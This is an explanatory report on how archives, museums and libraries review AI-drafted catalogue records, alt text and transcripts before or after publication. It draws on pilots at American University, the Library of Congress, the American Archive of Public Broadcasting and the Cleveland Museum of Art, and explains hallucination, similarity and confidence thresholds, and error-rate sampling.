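# Human review of AI-generated content before public release in archives, museums and historical research

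## What is being reviewed, and why does it matter?

In archives and museums, human review of AI-generated content means that a person checks text written by an AI model before the public reads it. Most of this text is descriptive. Archives, museums and special-collections libraries (the parts of libraries that keep manuscripts, photographs and rare books) publish titles, dates, summaries, captions and transcripts so that people can find out what the institution holds. A growing number now have a model write the first version, which is an AI draft until somebody approves it.

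### The texts, and who used to write them

A catalogue record is the structured entry for one item or group of items. It has fields such as title, creator, date, subject and description, and the contents of those fields are the item's metadata. A visual description puts what an image shows into words for people who cannot see it. The short form used in web pages is called alt text, and screen-reader software reads it aloud.

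An archive that receives forty boxes of one family's letters will usually write a finding aid, a guide to the collection as a whole, rather than describe each letter. According to Harvard's *An Overview of Finding Aids*, the guide usually covers who created the material, how much of it there is, how it is arranged and what restrictions apply, and often lists the boxes or folders. One usage in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *finding aid* treats the guide as a surrogate for the collection, which is a fair account of how people use it. Researchers decide from the finding aid whether to order a box, so they probably won't order one that is misdescribed.

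Archivists write finding aids themselves, and the work takes historical research as well as filing. Captions and transcripts for single items were often written by volunteers and student workers, and only for selected items, because there were so many and the task needed no specialist training, according to a working group convened by the library cooperative OCLC. *Exploring AI uses in archives and special collections* (James, 2025) summarises the discussions of the group, whose members came from the British Library, Yale University and the US National Archives, among others. The National Archives still relies on a volunteer programme, Citizen Archivist, for tags and transcriptions.

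James mentions no routine second reader for this earlier work. Nobody expected transcripts to be perfect, given bad handwriting and bad audio, and one member of the group wanted AI transcripts to be "good, but not perfect" as well. Expectations for library catalogues were higher, since a record that names the wrong person misinforms everyone who consults it. People often ask whether AI drafts are worse than what came before, but there is very little to compare them with. The group noted that hardly any studies compare the error rates of AI with those of professional cataloguers.

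### How a model drafts a description

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. *NoLan* (2026), a paper on why such models invent objects, examines the two main parts of LLaVA, a widely studied model. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers. A language model, of the kind that runs a chatbot, receives those numbers with a written prompt and produces text one word or word fragment at a time. To draft a catalogue description, staff can put the existing metadata (a title, a date, a photographer's name) into the prompt and ask for a paragraph about the image.

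The model draws each new word y from a probability distribution p(y | v, x, w), where v is the image, x is the prompt and w is everything the model has written so far. This procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the image. If x and w make a word very likely, the model may write it regardless of what the image shows. A statement that the source does not support is called a hallucination. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term broadly, for any text from such a model that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image.

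*NoLan* tested whether the vision encoder or the language model is at fault. LLaVA's vision encoder, run alone, could accurately detect whether an object was in a picture, yet complete models still named objects that were absent. The paper then compared the model's word probabilities with and without the image. The two distributions were more similar when the model hallucinated, which suggests that the image had little influence and the model was relying on language patterns instead.

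*Watch Closely* (2025) gives two causes of invented objects. The visual part of the model perceives small things poorly, and the language part relies more on learned language patterns as the text grows, because the image makes up a shrinking share of what the model is working from. If this holds for heritage images, the end of a long visual description should be more likely to contain invented objects than a single line of alt text.

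Text supplied with an image can also mislead a model. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) cites work in which models followed the accompanying text even where it contradicted the image. Existing catalogue metadata helps a model with facts that no picture contains, such as the name of a sitter, but a wrong title in the old record can be repeated in the new description in more polished prose. Most of this research uses questions about everyday pictures, such as those of elephants and cars, so it explains the mechanism but does not give an error rate for glass negatives or temple bronzes.

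AI drafts usually read well, and reviewers can easily take that as a sign of accuracy. *Polytropos* (2026) tested fifteen vision-language models on 750 museum artefacts and automatically screened every description for grammar, coherence and completeness. Only five of the models passed more than 90 per cent of the time, so fluency is less universal than people assume. The screen deliberately left out factual and cultural correctness, so a well-written description that named the wrong god would pass. A reviewer who reads an AI draft without looking at the object is checking much the same things as the screen.

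### Why institutions use AI drafts anyway

The plainest reason is the amount of material each cataloguer has to handle. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a collaboration between the Library of Congress and the Boston broadcaster GBH, preserves historic American radio and television. King, Mango and colleagues report in *Outside the Black Box* that in early 2026 it had about 271,000 digitised items and two full-time-equivalent cataloguers. A grant is paying to digitise 150,000 tapes over four years, which is 37,500 a year, or roughly 85 per cataloguer per working day. Even if the cataloguers worked only on these tapes, they would have a little over five minutes for each.

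King and colleagues conclude that a traditional workflow cannot keep up, and they use AI to find the useful moments in a recording so that a cataloguer can write the record from them. An intern writing for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting (2026) describes how two interns used tools that include machine learning to document the people who appear in programmes.

Digitisation makes the shortage worse because a collection needs more description online. As James points out, an archive could once sum up a collection as "45 linear feet" or "mostly typescripts". That was enough for a reader who could look through the boxes. Online, an image with no title or text of its own is very hard to find.

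The US National Archives calls this shortage the "descriptive gap". Its *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* includes a pilot that fills in descriptive metadata from the content of documents, and another that summarises topics for a collection of billions of digital objects. Another system, now past the pilot stage, generates tags and topics for about two million records to tailor what visitors see in the agency's museum. The inventory entry has no information on whether people check those tags. According to James, volunteers do check AI-generated metadata elsewhere at the agency, and there is so much metadata that the agency still needs them.

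Checking also takes the same five minutes per tape. A model can remove most of the work of writing, but anyone who checks each draft against the recording still has to open the recording.

### The accessibility deadlines

Public bodies in the United States also have a legal reason to produce descriptions quickly. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids state and local governments to discriminate on the basis of disability. It covers state universities, city libraries and county museums, but not federal agencies or private museums. In April 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a rule requiring these bodies' websites and apps to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, version 2.1, level AA. For a digital collection this may mean alt text for images, captions and audio description for video, and full transcripts for sound recordings. Many institutions have none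 of these for much of what they hold.

On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadlines by a year. Public bodies with a population of 50,000 or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special district governments have until 26 April 2028. The National Federation of the Blind sued in May to restore the original dates, arguing that the government had skipped the public consultation the law requires. In late November, Market Business News' *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* still gave the later dates.

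One of the Department's reasons bears directly on AI drafts. In 2024 it had expected technology to reduce the work, but by 2026 it had concluded that generative AI does not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale, and that public bodies must therefore do more by hand. The nearest figure for readiness comes from schools, not heritage. Higher Ed Dive's *Colleges get another year to comply with web accessibility deadlines* reports a 2025 survey in which 14 per cent of respondents said their school districts had finished or nearly finished the work.

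Part of the rule may not apply to digitised collections. It exempts "archived web content" if the material predates the deadline, the institution keeps it only for reference, research or recordkeeping, it sits in an area clearly marked as an archive, and nobody has altered it since archiving. The American Library Association's *Balancing ADA Title II Exceptions and Patron Needs* warns that the last condition is a problem for archives, which seldom edit a scan but often update its metadata. Putting a scan into a new online exhibit or a course ends the exemption, and institutions must make even exempt material accessible to a disabled reader who asks for it.

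A library that uses AI to improve the records of an old, exempt collection may bring that collection under the rule. It would then need visual descriptions and transcripts that are good enough to use, which it previously needed only on request. The safest reading is the American Library Association's, that the exceptions help a library decide what to do first. *Applying the Rule to Library Content* gives priority to material in current courses, current subscriptions and anything newly digitised, while oral recordings or texts in obscure dialects might count as an undue burden.

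### Why a wrong record lasts

Catalogues contained many errors before archives used AI to write them. One of the broadcasting archive's collections holds about 8,000 radio recordings from Puerto Rico. About 2,000 had no metadata beyond a local identification number. For more than 4,000 others, King and colleagues found that the title in the contributor's inventory did not match the recording, which put the dates and descriptions in doubt as well. These errors surfaced only during quality checks after digitisation.

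Errors like these last because people rely on the record instead of checking the item itself. They read a tape's title to decide whether to play it, and hardly anyone plays one just to see if the title is right. A mistitled recording therefore never reaches the listener who would have noticed the error, and someone who plays it expecting something else may move on without reporting the mistake.

Meanwhile, others copy and cite the record. Aggregators such as Europeana and the Digital Public Library of America gather copies of records from many institutions into a single search page. Search engines index the original and the copies, and historians may quote a date from the record in a footnote. When the institution corrects its own page, none of these change with it. An aggregator updates its copy only when it collects the record again, and a printed footnote cannot be updated.

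Museum catalogue records also end up in research datasets. The 750 artefacts in *Polytropos* came with catalogue metadata from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the J. Paul Getty Museum, taken from a corpus that accompanied an earlier project. If a curator now corrects an attribution in the museum's catalogue, the correction will not reach the corpus or the later study.

Readers also tend to believe a record because of whose website it is on. They are more likely to trust the date under a photograph on a museum's website than on an anonymous web page, whether a curator researched the date or a model guessed it. Nobody seems to have measured how often errors spread like this or how much harm they do. The concern is based on how catalogues work and on examples like the Puerto Rican recordings. What AI changes is mainly the scale. A volunteer working from a faulty inventory might get a few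 dozen captions wrong, while a model using the same inventory could repeat its mistakes in several thousand descriptions overnight.

### Three levels of checking

Full review means that a person checks every AI draft, or every core field in it, before release. Core fields are those other people will rely on, typically names, dates and titles. The term doesn't specify how thorough each check must be. One reviewer might compare the draft with the photograph and the old accession file, while another might only read it to see whether it makes sense and click "approve".

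In partial review, people check only some drafts. They may check a random sample, the drafts that a machine flags as doubtful, or the most-viewed pages after release, when the public has already seen the errors.

Release without review means that drafts go online without anyone assigned to check them. An institution can do this with a whole class of material, or it can use a score to decide which drafts to release. James describes a case that used a confidence score, which is a system's estimate of how likely its own output is to be right. In her illustration, anything scoring above 70 per cent goes to users unchecked. The collection is partly reviewed if somebody checks the rest, but no one reviews the records above the threshold. Even if the score is accurate, a draft that scores 71 per cent has a 29 per cent chance of being wrong. James also cautions that, because the score comes from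 the model itself, it reflects the model's training as much as the quality of the text.

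## How does full review before release work?

American University in Washington, D.C., has a written rule requiring full review, and its librarians have published an account of the work involved. *Making Hidden Collections Visible* (Davis, Mundt and Nellis, 2026) describes a pilot of Seeklight, a tool from the online journal archive JSTOR that drafts catalogue records and transcripts from scans. The library joined the programme in July 2025 as a charter member, so its staff also advise JSTOR on improving the tool. Two of the three authors lead the project, so this is an insiders' account, though they write frankly about what failed.

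### Choosing what the model may describe

The head archivist decides which collections go into Seeklight. Privacy law, copyright, the terms of donors' gifts, and university rules on data and AI exclude some material. Under its August 2025 policy, staff at American University Library (2025) also consider how much description already exists and weigh the harm a wrong description could do against the benefit of having the material online.

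The library picked five collections for the pilot. They were small enough for staff to check the output quickly, and varied enough to show where the tool was weak.

| Collection | Size | What staff wanted to test |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Hupka, Peace Corps volunteer in Colombia, 1963–65 | 444 images | AI drafts against existing human descriptions |
| Anne Williams, Peace Corps volunteer in India, 1965–67 | 119 letters | Handwriting and transcription |
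| Patrick Frazier, protest posters of the 1960s and 1970s | 188 posters | Images with little writing |
| Shannon & Luchs, Washington real-estate firm, 1920s–1970s | 356 folders | One description for a whole folder |
| Paul Jurmo, Peace Corps volunteer in the Gambia, 1976–79 | 191 images | Images with no background information |

When the article went to press, the reviewers had finished reviewing only the Hupka photographs and the Frazier posters. The head archivist had looked over the other three collections to see whether a proper review was worth the effort, so the findings for those are first impressions.

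### One photograph, from scan to record

One of Hupka's photographs shows three men on a bench eating watermelon. The head archivist uploads the scans and fills in the Context Box, a text field whose contents Seeklight applies to every file in the batch. The archivist entered one sentence for all 444 images, noting that Hupka took them while working in community development in Colombia between 1963 and 1965.

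Seeklight titled the picture "Three men eating watermelon on a bench" and gave it the subject headings "young men", "watermelons", "outdoor life", "nineteen sixties" and "community development". The last two probably came from the Context Box, since Davis and colleagues noticed that words in the box often became headings whether or not they suited the image.

The tool can fill fifteen fields. The library always uses seven, uses five where they apply (volume and issue numbers, for instance, only for periodicals) and discards three. Two specialists then divide the main fields. The acquisitions specialist edits the free-text titles and descriptions. The resource description specialist, who has traditional cataloguing training, mostly handles fields where the library must use an approved term. Subjects should come from the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a standard list of topics, and names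 from an authority file, which fixes one form of name for each person.

Hupka had already told the library who was in many of his pictures, so staff could retitle this one "Leon, John, and Martin Hupka eating watermelons on a bench" and record that all three were Peace Corps volunteers. They also deleted headings unrelated to the images.

The director of technical services gives the edited records a second review, which includes formatting the dates, replacing Seeklight's genre terms with the library's own and adding missing fields. The director then exports the records, reformats them for Quartex, the system behind the library's digital collections site, and adds local fields, including a notice that the description is AI-generated. Much of this work is a metadata coordinator's job, but that post was vacant during the pilot.

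American University Library's written rule requires a little less than this. A person must review core fields "such as title, description, and subject" in every record. For other fields, staff check a representative sample and use the tool's confidence scores to select more for review. In the pilot, the specialists also reviewed the names and creators in every record, and Davis and colleagues do not mention using confidence scores. The rule may loosen with experience, because the pilot aims partly to find out which fields need hardly any editing.

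If an error still gets through, readers can write to the archives with the record's web address, identifier and title. The library takes responsibility as an institution. Neither the policy nor the article names a person responsible for a particular record, although the coordinator will oversee quality control once one is appointed.

### What the reviewers changed

The posters gave the clearest results. Davis and colleagues report on 180 of the 188, and the reviewers left 174 titles (97 per cent) as Seeklight had drafted them. They accepted 152 descriptions (84 per cent) and 73 creator fields (41 per cent), but the subject headings in only 20 records (11 per cent) and the names in only 5 (3 per cent). At least 175 of the 180 records therefore needed a change. Full review at American University means editing the drafts, and a reviewer who could only approve or reject them would have had to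 reject nearly all of them.

Many of the changes were to form, and the draft would not have misled anyone without them. Seeklight does not consult the official list of headings or the authority file, so it produced sensible terms that broke the rules, often by leaving out the place. The rules matter because about 60,000 items on the library's site already use the official headings, and a record that uses a variant won't be grouped with them. *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy* (Chan, 2026) describes the same weakness in language models generally. It proposes connecting the model to the Library of Congress's live lists so that it can look terms up, which would spare reviewers some of this work.

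Title edits were also mostly stylistic. "Poster advocating for the release of political prisoners" became "Free All Political Prisoners protest poster", which uses the poster's own slogan.

The descriptions contained more serious problems. For a 1971 anti-war poster, Seeklight described a caricature of three men in military and political dress plotting over a map. The reviewers recognised the men as Richard Nixon, drawn as Napoleon, Hubert Humphrey and Henry Kissinger. Without their names, a historian searching the site for Nixon would not have found the poster. For another poster, with the slogan "Come Home to Israel", the draft interpreted the crowd of cut-out figures as "suggesting a diverse and welcoming community", a phrase the reviewers cut. Davis and colleagues classify this draft as focusing on visual elements at the expense of context, but the phrase also presented the poster's promotional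 message as description.

The Hupka photographs needed more work. Titles again came out best, but staff had to correct the other fields in most records, largely because they had information that the tool lacked. They spent considerable time comparing drafts with the donor's descriptions. A fault during the upload had left many records with no subject headings. The library could fix this only by deleting the batch and starting again, which it chose not to do.

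Staff now paste the donor's descriptions into the Context Box with instructions to match each one to a file name, which makes the drafts more accurate and means they need much less editing. The box's character limit allows only fifteen to twenty images at a time, so the Hupka collection would take between 23 and 30 uploads.

American University Library acknowledges in its policy that AI drafts add less value when staff already know a lot about the material. For the Jurmo photographs, the donor supplied no information about individual images, and on a first look the drafts seemed about as good as what a cataloguer with no inside knowledge would write. The tool probably helps most with collections like this, but reviewers also have the least to check the drafts against. Staff could compare drafts for Hupka's pictures with the donor's notes, but for Jurmo's they have only the picture and whatever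 they can recognise in it.

The real-estate folders were the clearest failure. JSTOR had not recommended Seeklight for describing whole folders, but the library tried it as an experiment. The tool analysed only a sample of each folder's pages. For one folder of 111 pages, it wrote a fluent paragraph about appraisals, leases and correspondence that mostly restated what staff had typed into the Context Box. Davis and colleagues say the output looked plausible at first glance, and a reviewer who hadn't opened the folder would have had little reason to object. They think the collection is worth another try with fuller instructions. Users have to delete the files and upload them again for each new attempt, because Seeklight does not let them refine a prompt.

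Transcription went much better. In the preliminary review of the Williams letters, Seeklight handled typing, handwriting and odd page layouts. The practical problems were that staff could not download transcripts in bulk and that Seeklight made one transcript per letter, while the library's site needs one per page. The library had to build a small application to split them.

The only information Davis and colleagues give about time is that the library now produces metadata at roughly three times its earlier rate. They do not give minutes per record or separate the specialists' editing time from the director's clean-up time. They also do not explain how they calculated the earlier rate, which matters in a department with vacant posts. The exact multiple is therefore uncertain, but a substantial gain is believable because the poster drafts were best in titles and descriptions, the fields that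 take the most writing.

### Choosing from suggestions at the Library of Congress

The Library of Congress has tested a narrower role for the reviewer. Its Exploring Computational Description experiments, which began in 2022, use AI to draft records for uncatalogued ebooks. Schumann, Kühler and Mergel (2026), in *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books*, put the initial budget at $250,000 and say about twelve cataloguers took part in testing. The first two phases ran outside the library's normal cataloguing.

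Subjects are the hard part of a record for a model, because it has to work out what the book is about and then build a heading from official terms. *Toward Piloting Computational Description*, a Library of Congress presentation on the second phase, includes the record for a book called *TV Socialism*. One of the record's headings combines television broadcasting, social aspects and Eastern Europe, in that order.

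In the second phase, a language model read the ebook and proposed headings. Software then searched the official lists for the terms closest in meaning and ranked them. Expert reviewers marked each suggestion as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, and could add a comment. The prototype cataloguing screen shows confidence levels and the records of similar books, and the cataloguer picks or rejects each suggestion. The cataloguer also chooses the author's entry in the authority file, because the model usually finds the author's name but the ebook may not contain enough information to show which person of that name wrote it.

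Reviewers left about 250 comments on subjects they had marked "wrong". Many of the terms were nearly right, but had their parts in the wrong order or were entered in the wrong field. Others lacked a place, or named a place that covered only part of the book. In the comments, reviewers called some of these too broad or too narrow, so the four grades did not separate the errors very clearly.

The accuracy figures vary with the project phase and the scoring method. For the first phase, the executive summary of the Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description* reports over 95 per cent accuracy for identifiers, authors and titles, and under 30 per cent for genre. Caroline Saccucci, who co-leads the project, gave Weinryb-Grohsgal a less favourable account in *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books*. No model reached the library's 95 per cent target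 except on the library's own control numbers. On subjects, a specialised indexing tool reached 35 per cent and language models 26 per cent.

The target and the 26 per cent are F1 scores. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and R is recall, the share of the right answers that the model found. If a cataloguer gave a book four headings and the model suggests five, two of which match, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.44.

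*Exploring Computational Description* (Saccucci and Potter, 2024) reports second-phase scores of about 80 per cent or more for most fields and 46 per cent for subjects. The subject score may understate the model's performance. The experiment scored the model on whether it matched the existing record, but according to the Library of Congress presentation, two human cataloguers often agree on subjects less than half the time. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be headings that another cataloguer would have chosen. The scores for titles and authors could be too high, because many of the ebooks contain a block of ready-made cataloguing data. The project team listed as an open question how far the models had relied on it.

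A third phase, which began in August 2024, moves the tests closer to real work. Cataloguers review drafts before a book is published, working in the library's own editor and in BIBFRAME, a newer record format. *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (Saccucci and Potter, 2025) appears to give the most recent figures, with up to 99 per cent for titles and authors and below 50 per cent for subjects and genre. These probably come mainly from the earlier phases, because the paper still lists the choice between BIBFRAME and the older format as a next step. Current models might do better. In 2025 the library held that performance did not justify full automation.

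Choosing a heading is quicker than composing one, but it can also mean less thinking. *Leave the Judgment to Me*, an essay on AI and subject cataloguing, quotes training material that separates working out what a resource is about from translating that into official terms. A cataloguer who starts from a ranked list can choose the terms without having thought much about the resource. Schumann and colleagues conclude from their interviews that reviewers need full cataloguing skills to notice a bad or biased suggestion, and some understanding of how the models work.

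Cataloguers would have much the same responsibility for AI-assisted records as they have for their own. Established cataloguers at the library already review their own records, and only trainees have a mentor or supervisor check theirs. A cataloguer who accepts an AI suggestion would likewise be the last person to see the record. The Library of Congress summary treats a miscatalogued book as a risk to the whole library's reputation.

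### Writing the record from evidence

Cataloguers at the American Archive of Public Broadcasting do the writing themselves. Much of the information they need from a television programme appears on screen for a few seconds, in the slate at the start of the tape, the captions that name speakers, and the credits. To find those moments by hand, they have to search through the whole file.

King and colleagues trained software to find them. Staff and interns labelled more than 100,000 still images in 18 categories, and partners at Brandeis University used the labelled images to build a classifier. It produces a page of stills, which the archive calls a visaid, for each programme. The cataloguer reads names and dates from the stills, watches parts of the video if necessary and types the record. The archive had made over 34,000 visaids by early 2026.

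Each page can also show a random sample of frames that the software did not label. If captions keep turning up in that sample, the cataloguer knows that the software is missing them. Someone reviewing a finished AI draft can't check for omissions this way, because the draft contains only what the model found.

For radio, cataloguers work from automatic transcripts. The transcripts contain misspellings and invented text, especially in instrumental music, but they were good enough for staff to identify series titles and subjects and to spot copyrighted or sensitive material. They are also added to the archive's search indexes, and King and colleagues describe no check on them first. Some AI text therefore affects what the public finds without an archivist having approved it.

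By the summer of 2026 the archive was testing a step that brings its design closer to American University's. In *What Do We Owe*, Leishman, an intern at the archive, describes how one model reads the caption in a still and another arranges the name and role as catalogue data. The cataloguer then corrects the result. After a switch to a better text-reading model in July, Leishman catalogued 26 episodes of the interview programme *Charlie Rose* in 90 minutes, about three and a half minutes each.

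That is faster than the five minutes or so per tape that the archive's staffing would allow, but it was a single test by one person and covered only the people in each programme, not a full description. An interview programme with few guests is probably easier than a news bulletin with dozens of speakers. The faster method also changes the cataloguer's job from typing names shown on screen to checking names that a model has typed.

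### Texts that AI may not write

Some institutions keep AI out of certain texts. According to a press account, the Science Museum in London bars generative AI from writing its public labels. The museum does not seem to have published the rule, so it is unclear whether a curator may, for example, rewrite an AI draft. Any such ban does not cover the museum's other work. According to Museums + Heritage, the Science Museum Group uses AI within its collections site, particularly to analyse photographs.

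If a museum bans AI-written labels, the people who already write and edit its labels remain responsible for them. A ban is also more practical for labels than for catalogue records, because a museum writes far fewer labels.

Norway's National Museum (Nasjonalmuseet) limits AI descriptions to what a viewer can observe. Its principles, set out in *Responsible use of AI in the collection*, rule out interpretation and guesses about what an artist meant. The phrase about a "welcoming community" on the American University poster would break that rule. A reviewer can apply the rule by looking at the picture, which is much simpler than judging whether an interpretation is sound.

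Many museums have yet to decide how to respond to generative AI. In April 2026, the Museum Publishing Digital Interest Group's *Generative AI and Museum Publishing* (2026) still listed on its agenda the question of whether publishers should resist the technology or try to manage it. In the group's survey, eleven people wrote that they had not used it or would not use it.

Both bans and full review depend on staff disclosing when a draft came from AI. At the session Museums + Heritage reported on, a speaker named Murphy said many people use AI without declaring it because they are unsure whether they are allowed to use it. An editor who receives an undeclared AI draft will treat it as a colleague's own work.

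## What do institutions do when there is too much to review?

Reviewers at Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, took about two minutes to check each AI draft. At that speed, one person could check 225 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and all five of American University's pilot collections in under six days, if the drafts needed little editing.

Other institutions have far more text to review. The Cleveland Museum of Art's *Making Art Accessible to All* describes a project covering more than 68,000 objects. The art newsletter Fakewhale reports in *The National Gallery of Art in Washington Uses AI* (2026) that the gallery has more than 140,000 AI descriptions. The US National Archives has AI tags on about two million records. The table shows how long one person would take to check each set, assuming a working year of 220 days, or 1,650 hours.

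| Texts | Number | Hours at two minutes each | Working years at two minutes | Working years at five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual descriptions, Cleveland | 68,000 | 2,270 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Visual descriptions, Washington | 140,000 | 4,670 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Tags, US National Archives | 2,000,000 | 66,700 | 40 | 101 |

The two art museums could review everything, but it would be expensive. One full-time reviewer could check everything in Cleveland in about seventeen months. The National Archives would need forty people for a year just to check the tags in its museum.

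Writing the descriptions by hand would take much longer than checking them. Cooper Hewitt's *Prioritizing Image Descriptions and Digital Equity* (2020) reports that staff from seven departments at the Smithsonian's design museum wrote 842 descriptions in three weeks. At that pace, describing the museum's more than 210,000 objects would have taken over fourteen years.

### Cleveland's automatic check

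The Cleveland Museum of Art started in the summer of 2023 by spending several months on a style guide for visual descriptions with Prime Access Consulting, an accessibility firm led by disabled experts. Descriptions may be up to 75 words long and may cover only what the image shows, such as shape, colour, texture and the position of things. Curators write about emotion, meaning and outside context elsewhere on the page.

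Staff then wrote descriptions by hand and revised them after comments from the firm. Infobae's *Los museos recurren a la IA para redefinir los recorridos* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article, says people wrote the first 1,600, a little over 2 per cent of the total.

The project then stopped for more than a year because the available models could not follow the guide well enough. It resumed in 2025 with Google's Gemini model and money from Google Arts & Culture. Staff spent months refining the prompts, which included rules from the guide and some of the handwritten descriptions as examples. The rest of the descriptions went online in the spring of 2026.

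People therefore did much of the work before the drafts existed. This is efficient because a better prompt can improve 66,000 descriptions, while a reviewer's correction improves one. The word limit may also help, since *Watch Closely* suggests that models invent more objects as a text gets longer.

Before a description goes live, software calculates its cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the text matches the image. Descriptions that reach a set threshold go straight onto the website, and the rest go to a person. The museum's account does not give the threshold, the share of drafts that fell below it or an error rate, so it does not show how many descriptions staff read.

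The museum attaches each description to an image instead of to the artwork's record, because a text about the front of a statue would be wrong for a photograph of its back. Its databases store whether a person or a model wrote the text. Staff can replace AI text with their own, but the software doesn't let AI text replace human text, so the museum could later run a better model over the whole collection without losing anything people wrote.

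As the museum describes it, that field only shows whether text came from a human or an AI, so an AI draft that a reviewer read and approved unchanged would look the same as one that nobody had read. A third value for "AI, reviewed" would distinguish the two and show how much of the collection people had checked.

The Cleveland Museum of Art's policy, *AI in Service of Art, Learning, and Accessibility*, promises "Human review for all public-facing outputs". The museum's system of publishing outputs directly when they are above a threshold does not fit the ordinary meaning of that promise, though it may count its work on the guide and the prompts as review. For a smaller job, the gallery exhibit *What Does Art Sound Like?*, curators did review and revise every AI description.

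### What a similarity score can miss

To compare a text with an image, software first turns each of them into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model that makes the lists has usually learned from pictures with captions, so that a picture and a suitable caption get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how far two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

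The top line multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so only direction counts. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no simple meaning. Suppose an embedding had only three. The first stands for a person holding an animal, the second for a vase, and the third is positive for a lamb and negative for a dog. A painting of a shepherd with a lamb might be (6, 0, 1). If the software mistakenly gives the painting a description of a vase, (0, 6, 0), the score is 0 and a reviewer sees the description.

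Now suppose the draft describes the shepherd as holding a small white dog, which gives (6, 0, −1). The products are 36, 0 and −1, which add up to 35. Each list has a length of √37, so the score is 35/37, or about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, the museum would publish the draft with the dog in it.

The draft scores well despite the wrong animal because nearly everything in it is right. A miscounted crowd or a lute described as a guitar could pass the same way. The check should be good at catching gross failures, such as a text attached to the wrong picture.

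Cleveland's check may also catch some invented objects, because a vision encoder working alone can detect what is in a picture, as *NoLan* found. But that experiment tested for particular objects, while Cleveland's score covers a whole description at once. The museum could find out how much its check catches by having people read some of the drafts that passed.

### Confidence scores have a different weakness

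Unlike a similarity score, a confidence score may not involve a fresh comparison with the image. Staff can read it as a probability only if the system is calibrated, so that, for example, 90 per cent of the drafts that score 90 per cent are right.

If 50,000 drafts pass a threshold with an average confidence score of 95 per cent and the system is calibrated, 2,500 of them are wrong. If the system is overconfident and only 85 per cent are right, 7,500 are wrong. The scores are the same in both cases, so somebody has to check a batch of high-scoring drafts to find out whether the system is overconfident.

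Some scores are based on the probability the model assigned to each word. A hallucinated word that follows naturally from the preceding text has a high probability and raises the score, so it will tend to pass a threshold.

Staff also need to know whether the score applies to each statement or to the whole description. If a description makes ten statements, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰), so about one such description in four will contain a mistake.

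The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The National Archives is testing software to find and redact personal information in digitised records before the public sees them. Missing a medical detail about a living person is much worse than assigning a poor topic tag, so a threshold that suits tagging would be far too loose for redaction.

### What ten hours of sampling can show

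Checking a random sample is the quickest way to find out how many errors a threshold lets through. Suppose a reviewer spends ten hours checking a random 300 of Cleveland's 68,000 descriptions, at two minutes each, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The reviewer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the descriptions, or about 680 records, are wrong.

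If the reviewer finds six errors instead, the best estimate of the error rate is 2 per cent, or 1,360 records. The 95 per cent range is wide, from roughly 500 to 2,900 records, but good enough to decide whether to publish. A sample of 3,000 with no errors would lower the upper limit to about 0.1 per cent, or 68 records, and would take a hundred hours to review.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they miss half of the errors, a clean sample of 300 only rules out error rates above about 2 per cent.

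Errors may also cluster. If nearly all of a collection's 680 bad records were in the Japanese prints, a general sample of 300 might include only a handful of those prints and miss the cluster. Sampling each department separately solves this, but checking 300 drafts in each of ten departments would again take a hundred hours. Even then, staff would know roughly how many records were wrong but not which ones.

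### Washington reviews the popular works first

The National Gallery of Art reviews its descriptions after publishing them. According to Fakewhale, which cites the project's announcement, staff plan to review every description eventually, starting with the most-viewed images. The gallery labels the descriptions as automatic and asks readers to report errors. A conference talk summary by staff from the Cleveland museum and the gallery (Bobinac and Demarest, 2026) confirms that both museums set out to describe every primary image online. It gives no totals or order of review, so the Fakewhale newsletter is the only source here for the figure of 140,000 and the order.

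Reviewing popular works first makes sense if a few pages get most of the visits. If 5 per cent of the pages got half the views, for example, one person could cover half of all views in about six weeks by checking 7,000 descriptions.

But most visitors to a museum's website can presumably see the pictures and have little reason to open a visual description, so the most-viewed pages may not be the ones blind visitors use most. If the gallery can count how often people open the descriptions, those counts would be a better guide than page views, although they would miss screen-reader users who hear the text automatically.

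Fakewhale also objects that little-known artists wait longest for review. Reviewed descriptions are easier to use in teaching and research, which brings those works more visits and could push the others further down the queue. Fakewhale suggests choosing works by likely error and visual complexity as well as by traffic, with some random sampling. The sampling also matters because models have probably been trained on more text about famous paintings than about obscure prints, so the error rate on popular pages may understate the rate on the rest.

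Staff will have to decide about descriptions like the one for *Untitled (Abstract)*, a 1963 lithograph on the National Gallery of Art's *Mavis Pusey* page. The description, which Fakewhale identifies as automatic, compares the black shapes to a city skyline seen from an odd angle, or to puzzle pieces.

The National Gallery of Art's guidelines for human authors, *Collection Image Descriptions*, call for leaving out personal interpretation but allow comparisons with familiar objects to make a detail vivid, so a reviewer could reasonably keep the skyline or cut it. The description's clearer problems are that it has only 79 words, while the guidelines call for about 100 to 300, and that it never mentions that the work is a print, although the medium and orientation should appear in the opening sentences. It also describes the shapes as "cut out and layered", which could make someone who can't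 see the image imagine a collage.

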